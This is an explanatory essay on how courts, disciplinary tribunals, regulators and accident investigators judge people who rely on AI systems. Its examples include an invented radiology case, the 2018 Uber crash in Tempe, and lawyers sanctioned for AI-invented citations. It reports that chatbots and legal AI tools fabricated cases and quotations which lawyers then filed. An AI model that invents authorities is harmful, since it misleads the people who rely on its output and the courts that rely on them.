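# How courts, inquiries and oversight bodies judge whether a human working with AI acted responsibly

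## Who judges the operator, and what responsibility means

People increasingly make important decisions with AI systems. Doctors read scans that software has already marked, and test drivers sit in cars that steer themselves. When such a decision leads to harm, an outsider has to judge whether the person acted responsibly. Researchers in law, psychology, military ethics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have each examined part of that judgement, mostly without drawing on one another's work.

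In an invented case, a radiologist reads a chest scan on which the hospital's AI system has drawn a box around a small spot in the left lung and given it a high suspicion score. She looks at the spot, takes it for an old scar and reports the scan as clear. Eleven months later the patient has a tumour in the same place, too far advanced for surgery.

The radiologist is the operator, the person who uses, supervises or acts on the output of an AI system at the moment of decision. Her employer, the hospital, bought the software, set the number of scans per shift and wrote the rules for disagreeing with the software. A company made the system and set the threshold at which it marks a scan. The patient is the injured person, who may want money, an explanation or both. The adjudicator is any outside person or body that judges the operator afterwards. That may be a judge or jury if the patient sues,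 or a medical board if someone complains. A regulator or an inquiry may also review the same reading. The reading was a human-AI team decision because both the radiologist and the software contributed to the outcome, even though they disagreed.

### Five senses of "responsible"

If the patient asks whether the radiologist was responsible, the answer depends on what "responsible" means. In *Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2016) borrows a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a drunken sea captain, in which the word changes meaning from one clause to the next without confusing the reader. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, and through his drinking he was also responsible for losing the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but the courts held him responsible.

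British researchers have drawn up a similar list for AI. Four project teams studying responsibility in autonomous systems met in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023 and wrote a short statement of what they agreed on, RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* (2023). S. Kate Devitt (2022) phrases the declaration's five senses of responsibility as questions in a chapter on civilian harm by military human-AI teams, which Devitt later revised to include the declaration. The questions apply to the radiologist as follows.

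| Sense | Question | In the radiology case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made this happen? | The tumour did the damage; the clear report delayed treatment |
| Moral | Who is accountable or answerable? | Whether anyone may fairly blame the radiologist, or ask her to explain herself |
| Legal | Who is liable? | Whether she, the hospital or the maker must pay or face a penalty |
| Role | Whose duty was it to act? | Her duty to read with care; the hospital's duty to train and staff |
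| Virtue | How trustworthy is this person or organisation? | Whether she is generally careful, and whether the hospital is |

Courts decide whether someone is responsible in the legal sense. In an ordinary negligence claim, they consider the other senses along the way, asking what duty the radiologist owed, whether she fell short of it, and whether the shortfall caused the harm. They measure the duty by the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person, or a reasonable member of a profession, in the same circumstances. Virtue matters more to a professional board, which may have to decide whether she should go on practising.

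The causal step can be difficult even when no machine is involved. Talbert supposes that the captain's ship would have survived the storm under a sober captain, and would also have survived the drunken captain in fair weather, so its loss required both the storm and the drunkenness. The tumour and the clear report are related in the same way, and if the software had also missed the spot, its error would be a third contribution to weigh.

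Legal ideas of fault rely on moral responsibility, even though courts don't give verdicts on it. Devitt defines an action as reckless if the person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and as negligent if the person does not consider the probable harmful consequences. A radiologist who suspected cancer but signed the report anyway to get through her list would be reckless, while one who signed it without considering the risk would be negligent. The legal test of negligence is broader than Devitt's definition, since a doctor who weighs a risk but misjudges it badly can still fall below the standard of care.

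Moral responsibility can also stop short of blame. In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener argues that anyone who causes a kind of harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. Kiener's example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The parents may still ask the driver what happened and whether he took care, and he would wrong them by shrugging it off. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not count this as genuine moral responsibility, and the argument for it is an inference to the best explanation. But it does separate two things an injured patient may want, because a radiologist can owe the patient an honest account of her reasoning without owing anything else.

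### Three conditions for blame

Blame requires more than a causal link. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but blaming them seems wrong.

Devitt, drawing on Talbert's book, names three conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had freedom to decide, meaning autonomy and agency over the decision, must have known the situation, and must have had the capacity to act on their intentions as events unfolded. Devitt also turns these conditions into interview questions for operators. Philosophers usually name two conditions, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Devitt's list in effect divides control into freedom and capacity, which is useful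 for work with machines because an operator may be free to overrule a system but have only half a second to do it.

**Freedom.** Software seldom forces anyone to do anything, but Devitt worries that information and decision layers can nudge or coerce people into going along with an algorithm's assessment. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in joint work, describes a slower process in which people under time pressure and uncertainty increasingly leave responsibility to the system, until it is hard to tell who owns the final decision. In the radiology case, the pressure could instead be to reject the software's assessment. If the software marks so many scans that the hospital caps weekly follow-up examinations, the radiologist has a reason unrelated to the image to dismiss the box.

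Whether the cap excuses the radiologist depends on whether it influenced her decision. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who does something for his own reasons while another man stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise and still seems responsible, though critics dispute whether the example rules out every alternative. By Frankfurt's reasoning, if the radiologist sincerely read the spot as a scar, the cap does little to excuse her, even though it would have blocked a follow-up anyway.

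**Knowledge.** An operator needs to understand the machine as well as the patient. Following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, Devitt argues that people working with AI must know what part of the task the system is doing, how well it is doing it and where it is likely to fail. A doctor who sees only a box and a score learns very little of that. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one AI model was trained on scans of patients who were either standing or lying down. Those lying down tended to be sicker, so the model learned to predict severe illness from a patient's position. A doctor who saw only its output could not have known whether a prediction was based on posture or disease.

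Operators can also fail to understand a situation when all the facts are in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The radiologist in the invented case did the opposite and rejected a correct output. If the software had passed a scan as clear and she had signed it despite a shadow she could see, automation bias would be a natural explanation.

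Ignorance is not always an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, a new employee at a fitness centre who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, his ignorance seems to be his own fault. The encyclopedia describes a long dispute over what else blame requires. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy hold that John is to blame only if he knew he was doing wrong when he discarded the booklet. Other philosophers think it is enough that he could reasonably have been expected to find out. A radiologist who skipped training on new software because she was busy would probably not be to blame on the first view, but might be on the second. Negligence law, which uses a reasonable-person standard, is much closer to the second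 view.

**Capacity to act.** Automation complacency is the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that is usually right. In a related lapse, British radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals as their watches went on. A complacent person is poorly prepared for a handoff, the moment when a machine passes control or the final decision to a person.

Devitt's example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond usefully. The test driver, who had been on her phone, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The year before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have kept the driver alert. Yet Devitt accepts that a driver with her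 eyes on the road could have seen Herzberg and taken over in time. The driver lacked the capacity to act at the end partly because of what she had done earlier and partly because of how Uber had arranged the work.

Something similar can happen in radiology. If the hospital had dropped its second human reader when it bought the software and left ninety seconds for each scan, the radiologist might have been allowed to request the patient's older images but had no time to open them.

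### The responsibility gap

If an AI system can weaken all three conditions, there may be harms for which nobody meets them. Andreas Matthias (2004) named this worry in *The responsibility gap*. On the traditional view, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, because the manual tells the operator what to expect and so gives them control of it. The manufacturer is responsible when the machine departs from the specification. Neither can predict what a machine that keeps learning in use will do, so Matthias concluded that neither can justly be held responsible for it. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects the idea because nobody would need the program where such an expert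 was available.

Hospitals, armies and car companies have since adopted that arrangement, and the hypothetical radiologist is the human expert Matthias thought would be absent. Her presence closes the responsibility gap on paper, but it actually does so only if she could decide freely, knew enough and had time to act.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, replies directly to Matthias with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash, but most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew the risk, weighed it and set off. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, knows what kinds of accident can happen but not when or where. The chapter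 allows for a responsibility gap where the consequences were truly unforeseeable.

The reply is persuasive for people who choose to use a system, but it fits the radiologist less well, because she came to work one morning and found the software installed. The hospital is more like the driver with epilepsy, because it knew the system would make mistakes and bought it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the responsibility gap can be closed, but courts must decide cases without waiting for them to agree. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a formal treatment of accountability in mixed groups of people and AI agents, describes a range of views from "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, to "deflationists", who trust existing institutions to handle it. The practical danger may instead be that too much blame falls on whoever was nearest the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish called that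 person's position the moral crumple zone, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) associates it especially with human checks that amount to rubber-stamping.

### What moves the verdict

The three conditions describe when blame would be fair. Whether real adjudicators apply them is an empirical question, and Devitt called for more research on "what factors affect how external adjudicators will judge" an operator's conduct. Those factors may include the radiologist's training and how long she looked at the spot, the machine's accuracy and consistency and whether it gives a reason for its box, and working conditions such as the length of her list and the hospital's cap on follow-ups. Adjudicators also differ in the test they apply and in what they know. A jury that hears about the tumour before it sees the scan, for example, knows something the radiologist didn't when she read it. Research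 would need to show which of these factors change the verdict, and by how much, when her reading of the image stays the same.

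## What courts, regulators and accident investigators each ask

The question an adjudicator has to answer shapes the verdict before the adjudicator looks at any evidence. Suppose the patient in the radiology case sues the hospital, complains to the medical board and goes to the police. Three bodies will then consider the same reading of the same scan. The hospital could lose the civil claim while the radiologist keeps her licence and never faces a criminal charge, and these outcomes would not contradict each other.

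The bodies also differ in their standard of proof, which is how sure they must be before they find a fact against someone. In most civil claims, the fact need only be more likely than not. English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

| Body | Question | Standard of proof | Possible result | Do the organisation's failings count? |
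|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Did the person fall short of reasonable care and so cause the harm? | More likely than not | Damages | Yes; the employer and the maker can be defendants too |
| Criminal court | Was the person reckless, or negligent to a gross degree? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, probation or a fine | As context, in sentencing, or in a separate charge against the company |
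| Professional tribunal | Is this person fit to practise? | Usually more likely than not; higher in some American states | Conditions, suspension or loss of licence | As context for the person's conduct |
| Regulator | Did the firm break the rules, and may it carry on? | Varies with the statute | Fine, conditions or suspension of a permit | Yes; the firm is usually the one under review |
| Safety investigator | What caused this, and how can others prevent a repeat? | No legal standard | Findings and recommendations | Yes, as a main subject |
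| Public inquiry | What happened, why, and what should change? | No fixed standard | Public report and recommendations | Yes, often as the main subject |

### Civil negligence

In *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects the usual steps of duty, breach and harm to be easy to apply in many cases of loss from AI. A radiologist plainly owes a duty to the patient whose scan she reads, so the dispute would be about breach and harm.

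Doing one's best is no defence to a claim of breach. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner on her third driving lesson hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. A court would probably make no allowance for a radiologist in her first week with new software either.

Courts compare professionals with their peers. Under the *Bolam* test (England, 1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), judges can reject a practice that has no logical basis, even if some experts support it. The test protects operators while a profession is still working out how to use a new tool, because respectable experts can be found to support different practices. Some American courts instead use the Learned Hand formula, which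 weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented.

The hospital's failings count fully here. The patient can sue the hospital for its own carelessness, such as poor training. The hospital is also vicariously liable, which means an employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. In many American states, a jury can also divide the fault between the parties in percentages.

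### How English civil law deals with AI

Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI, so lawyers in England have tried to work out in advance how the law would treat them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a government-supported group of judges, barristers and academics that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It consulted on a draft statement in January 2026 and published the final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the group as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales.

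The statement is not binding, but courts may give it weight. The High Court adopted the taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), within weeks of its publication. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*, noted that the draft covered only private law, and so not prosecutions. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce changed little between the draft and the final version.

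The UKJT starts from the point that AI is not a legal person. Software cannot owe a duty, be negligent or pay damages, so a court has to look for a human being or a company to hold liable. This also limits vicarious liability. A hospital is vicariously liable for a radiologist's negligence because she has committed a legal wrong. A program cannot commit one, so a patient harmed by its error would need another route, such as the hospital's own carelessness in choosing or checking the software. Another possibility is a non-delegable duty, which leaves an organisation liable when someone else does the work carelessly on its behalf. According to Mishcon de Reya, the final statement says more about this duty than the draft did.

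Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that doctors, lawyers, auditors and architects may be liable if they fail to use reasonable skill and care, and that what counts as reasonable will change as AI does. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, they may also be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have used it. A radiologist who reads scans without AI might therefore have a good defence today but a weak one in five years.

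Developers and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, carry more of the legal risk as the system does more by itself. The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that one or both would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on how autonomous the system was and on the supervision that people gave it or should have given it, so the operator's conduct would still matter. The radiology software only marks a spot and leaves the decision to a doctor, so on this reasoning she and the hospital would still bear most of the legal risk.

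The exception for unforeseeable acts can create a responsibility gap like the one Matthias described. If nobody could have foreseen what a system did, an injured person may have no negligence claim against anyone. This gap is narrower than Matthias's because courts ask whether that *kind* of act was foreseeable, and a hospital can foresee that a cancer detector will miss some cancers. Strict liability for defective products, which does not depend on fault, may cover some of the remaining cases.

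The operator may also be the party harmed, such as a business that loses money by relying on a faulty system. A court can then reduce the damages, though not to zero, for contributory negligence, the claimant's own share of the fault. Pinsent Masons quote two of the taskforce's examples: a user who ignores the system's warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear.

### Criminal law

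A prosecutor in an accident case has to prove much more than a lapse in care. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, a person acts recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it, and with criminal negligence if they fail to perceive such a risk. In both cases the conduct must be a "gross deviation" from what a reasonable person would have done, so an ordinary mistake that would lose a civil case is not a crime.

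English law has a similar threshold in gross negligence manslaughter. In the leading case, the anaesthetist John Adomako was supposed to be watching the equipment during an eye operation in 1987 when the tube carrying oxygen to the patient became disconnected. An alarm on the blood-pressure monitor sounded about four and a half minutes later. He checked the equipment and gave a drug to raise the pulse, but he did not check the tube, and the patient's heart stopped. The House of Lords upheld his conviction in 1994, holding that the jury must decide whether a breach of duty was so bad, in all the circumstances, that it should count as a crime. Those circumstances can include poor equipment and bad staffing, so an employer's failings may help an individual defendant.

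Ignorance can protect a defendant in criminal law even when it results from the defendant's own carelessness. Honey Rose, an optometrist, did not properly examine images of the back of a boy's eyes that showed a dangerous swelling. He died five months later, and a jury convicted her of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017 because a serious risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown her. An operator who never opens the scan behind an AI's "all clear" is obviously negligent in a civil court, but a manslaughter charge might similarly fail because the operator did not look.

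Companies can also commit crimes. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if it causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care and the way its senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach.

### Professional discipline

A disciplinary tribunal decides whether someone should go on working, so its question is partly about the future. In Britain, a medical tribunal first settles the facts on the balance of probabilities, then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired, and then chooses a sanction. Good conduct since the event can therefore matter a lot, whereas in a negligence claim it is usually irrelevant.

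The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester, shows how much a criminal verdict and a professional tribunal's judgement can differ. In 2011 she treated Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with sepsis, on a day when the hospital was short of senior cover and a computer failure delayed blood results. He died, and in 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. The medical tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended her for a year. The regulator appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off because it found that the tribunal had not given the jury's verdict enough weight. That August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It reasoned that the jury had decided whether she was guilty, while the tribunal had to decide what protecting the public required and could therefore consider the conditions she worked in.

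### Investigations without liability

Accident investigators aim to prevent future accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, does not assign fault or blame, and under its rules, its investigations have no adverse parties. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, but courts can admit the separate factual reports that its investigators write.

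Public inquiries work on a larger scale. The UK's Inquiries Act 2005 bars an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, although it may state facts from which readers will infer it. An inquiry can therefore look beyond individual guilt, as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry did. British courts had convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local post office branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting, often because the Horizon accounting software showed shortfalls. The trials dealt with what each sub-postmaster had done, while the inquiry examined how the Post Office and its supplier had let faulty software become the basis of prosecutions. Military inquiries into strikes can vary more, but those that consider the law usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available.

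### The Uber crash in Tempe

Several of these bodies examined the death of Elaine Herzberg in the Arizona crash that Devitt discusses. On the night of 18 March 2018, the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system when it struck Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the driver.

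| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; each switch discards the record of her movement |
| 1.5 | The system places an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
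| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and holds back its brakes for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was meant to act in that second, but nothing told her it had begun. Uber also had Volvo's emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking active, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

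Even so, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account had been streaming a television programme, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

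The Board found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and too little protection against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors. Uber rarely reviewed footage from the cameras in its cars, but it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew of the danger. The Board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, and none concerned Vasquez personally.

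The Board uses "probable cause" to mean the most likely explanation of an accident, but in criminal procedure the phrase means enough evidence to bring a charge, so the Board's finding is easily mistaken for a verdict. When prosecutors charged the driver, DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported the charge alongside the Board's finding, which it called the "main cause". A reader could easily take this as an official ruling that she was the most to blame, which the Board has no power to make.

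Other bodies had acted long before the Board finished. On 26 March 2018, eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor told the transport department to suspend Uber's tests in the state. By 29 March Uber had settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. Because of the settlement, no civil jury compared Uber's care with the driver's.

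The decision on Uber's criminal liability came a year later. The local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no reasons.

Arizona law did allow such a charge. Under *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company can commit an offence by failing in a specific legal duty, or through conduct that its directors or senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated. According to the Arizona Attorney General, an Arizona jury convicted a water company, Far West Water & Sewer, of negligent homicide in 2005 over deaths in a sewer tank. A prosecutor could have argued that Uber's managers tolerated phone use by hardly ever checking for it. Uber could have replied that it dismissed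 nine of the 18 operators it caught and retrained the rest. Polk's letter does not show whether she considered either argument.

Polk sent the driver's case back to the local prosecutor and asked for more evidence. She thought the video of the crash probably gave a false picture of the scene, and she wanted an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The NTSB also found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. Tempe police had already driven the same car slowly towards the site at night, and the officer at the wheel could see a colleague standing by the road from 637 feet away.

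A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. Her lawyer, Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that prosecutors had not presented the evidence to the grand jury fairly. Prosecutors said she had been watching the programme on her phone, but her lawyers said she had been reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data did not support this.

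The case never went to trial. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and that Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No judge found her solely liable, though some later accounts say one did. Uber's conduct came up only in arguments about her sentence. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that, with one person in the car, a crash was a matter of when, not if. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

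Negligent homicide would have required proof that Vasquez caused Herzberg's death by failing to perceive a grave risk. Arizona Revised Statutes' *13-1201. Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone is hurt. By pleading guilty to endangerment, Vasquez admitted a more culpable state of mind, conscious disregard of a risk, but the state did not have to prove that she had caused the death. The court therefore never had to decide whether a driver watching the road would have saved Herzberg.

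## Whether the operator could have known the AI was wrong

Polk asked what the person in the driver's seat in the Tempe crash would or should have seen, and the same question applies to anyone who relied on an AI system when it made a mistake. Missing the mistake is evidence of negligence if a careful person in the operator's place would have noticed it, but the operator may have done nothing wrong if nobody could have noticed it.

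Lawyers call this question foreseeability. Negligence law holds people responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, so an operator is at fault only if they had a reason to expect an error and some way to catch it. A reason to expect some error is rarely hard to show, because most people know that AI systems make mistakes. It is usually harder to decide whether the operator had a duty to check a particular output, and whether a check would have caught the error.

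### The cost of checking

The Learned Hand formula takes its name from the American judge who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

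B < P × L

The expected loss is P × L, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A precaution is weighed only against the part of that loss it would prevent, so a check that never catches an error isn't worth making, however little time or money it takes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer has an AI system draft a brief with 20 case citations, and that the system makes up one citation in 50. Looking up a case takes five minutes, so checking all 20 costs $500 at $300 an hour. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If a false citation leads to $20,000 in wasted fees and damage to the client's case, the expected loss from not checking is about $6,600. Checking would catch almost every fake and costs much less than that, so skipping it is negligent.

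Suppose a hospital's software clears chest scans by detecting faint patterns that no radiologist can see. It wrongly clears one patient in 2,000, and each missed cancer causes a loss of $1 million, so the expected loss is $500 a patient. A second look at the image costs a few dollars but wouldn't reveal the error. The only effective precaution is a further test, costing $3,000, for every patient the software clears. That is six times the expected loss, so the radiologist isn't negligent if she accepts the result. Htin goes further in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, arguing that when a system perceives what a clinician cannot, the burden of checking its output effectively approaches infinity.

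Courts rarely have such precise figures, and some scholars would rather judge negligence by fairness between the parties than by cost. Still, the formula shows why two operators who both trusted a wrong answer can deserve different verdicts.

### Citations that AI systems invented

Chatbots sometimes make up court cases, complete with judges and quotations. Lawyers who cite these "hallucinations" in court filings are the clearest real examples of people who skipped an easy check.

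The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers said he had not known that ChatGPT's content could be false. A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

In early 2023, ignorance of the risks of AI was at least a plausible excuse. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges of the English High Court called the risks of using AI for legal research "now well known". Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, had cited five non-existent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. Looking up one of the citation numbers would have shown that it belonged to a dispute over a charity's business rates. Forey denied using AI for research, though she later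 said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. An earlier judge could not determine whether she had used AI, but still found her conduct improper and unreasonable.

The High Court said that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. In a case heard alongside Forey's, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court cleared Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal in the housing case, of any fault because she had repeatedly asked Forey for copies of the missing cases and had referred everything to her supervising solicitor.

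American appeals courts took a similar view in 2026. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse, it is "certainly no longer so". The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations, mostly attributed to real decisions, so the lawyer had to read the cases, not just confirm that they existed.

Buying a specialist product does not remove the operator's duty to understand it. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer named Steven Howe had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the established legal publisher Westlaw, to draft an appeal. He then worked on the draft for six hours, but three false quotations remained. The brief also contained a claim that an earlier court had reversed a longer sentence, which that court had in fact upheld. Howe explained that he was unfamiliar with the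 program. The court said lawyers should not use a technology without knowing how it can mislead them, even when it comes from a trusted provider.

Steven Feldman, the defence lawyer in the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable*, put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The AI review failed to catch that 14 of the brief's 60 cases did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that he would have broken the rules even if his account were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them. In another New York case, described in the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, the filed papers still contained a line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated this as evidence that the lawyer had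 given up his duty to supervise what was filed under his name.

None of these courts objected to AI as such, but their rule is stricter than Hand's formula. If the imaginary drafting system invented only one citation in 1,000, the chance of a false one among 20 would fall to about 2% and the expected loss to about $400, less than the $500 cost of checking. The rulings make no exception for a tool that accurate. The High Court reasoned that judges must be able to rely on the integrity of the lawyers before them, and one false citation can damage that trust well beyond a single case. A defender of the formula could include that wider damage in L.

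Some courts have written the duty to check citations into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a new Florida requirement that filers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a similar certificate in 2024 but decided that existing duties were enough.

The number of rulings has grown quickly. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-software company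 Vaquill (2026). Many involve people representing themselves. When Elrod wrote in February 2026, the database had 239 American cases involving lawyers. Because these figures count rulings, they rise when judges look harder as well as when more people make mistakes.

### How candour and repetition change the penalty

Whether a lawyer should have caught a fake citation depends on what the lawyer could have known when filing, so candour afterwards doesn't change the answer. It does affect how the court responds: the High Court considers whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, along with other factors such as the cost to other parties and any effort to limit the damage. The main cases of 2025 and 2026 show how candour and a lawyer's record affected the outcome.

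| Case | Lawyer's response and record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* (England, June 2025) | Gave an explanation the first judge rejected; also responsible for false cases in another court | £2,000 in costs and a referral to her regulator |
| *Flycatcher* (New York, February 2026) | Gave evasive answers; filed fake cases three times despite warnings | Client lost by default; lawyer later ordered to pay $38,877.59 |
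| *Fletcher* (Fifth Circuit, February 2026) | Blamed public case databases and at first did not mention AI; had a previous sanction without a fine | $2,500 |
| *Farris* (Sixth Circuit, April 2026) | Admitted the error promptly; no discipline in 40 years | Removed from the appeal without pay and referred for possible discipline |

In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer, Heather Hersh, had accepted responsibility. A week earlier, another appeals court had fined a lawyer who admitted using AI to draft a brief with several non-existent cases. She paid $1,000 and faced a disciplinary referral, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Her fine was smaller than Hersh's, which fits Elrod's remark, but two cases from different courts can't show how much a confession reduces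 a sanction.

The Sixth Circuit gave Howe credit for his candour in *Farris* but still removed him from the case. He was representing a poor defendant at public expense, and his candour could not undo the delay to the defendant's criminal appeal, which had to start again with a new lawyer and new briefs. Earlier in 2026 the same court had sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for more than 24 fake citations and other misconduct, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports.

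Repetition weighed most heavily in *Flycatcher*. Feldman filed a new fake case while the judge was still deciding what to do about the earlier ones, and when she questioned him, he gave many answers, "only a few of which were true". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the client, which lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct, might have to sue him for malpractice.

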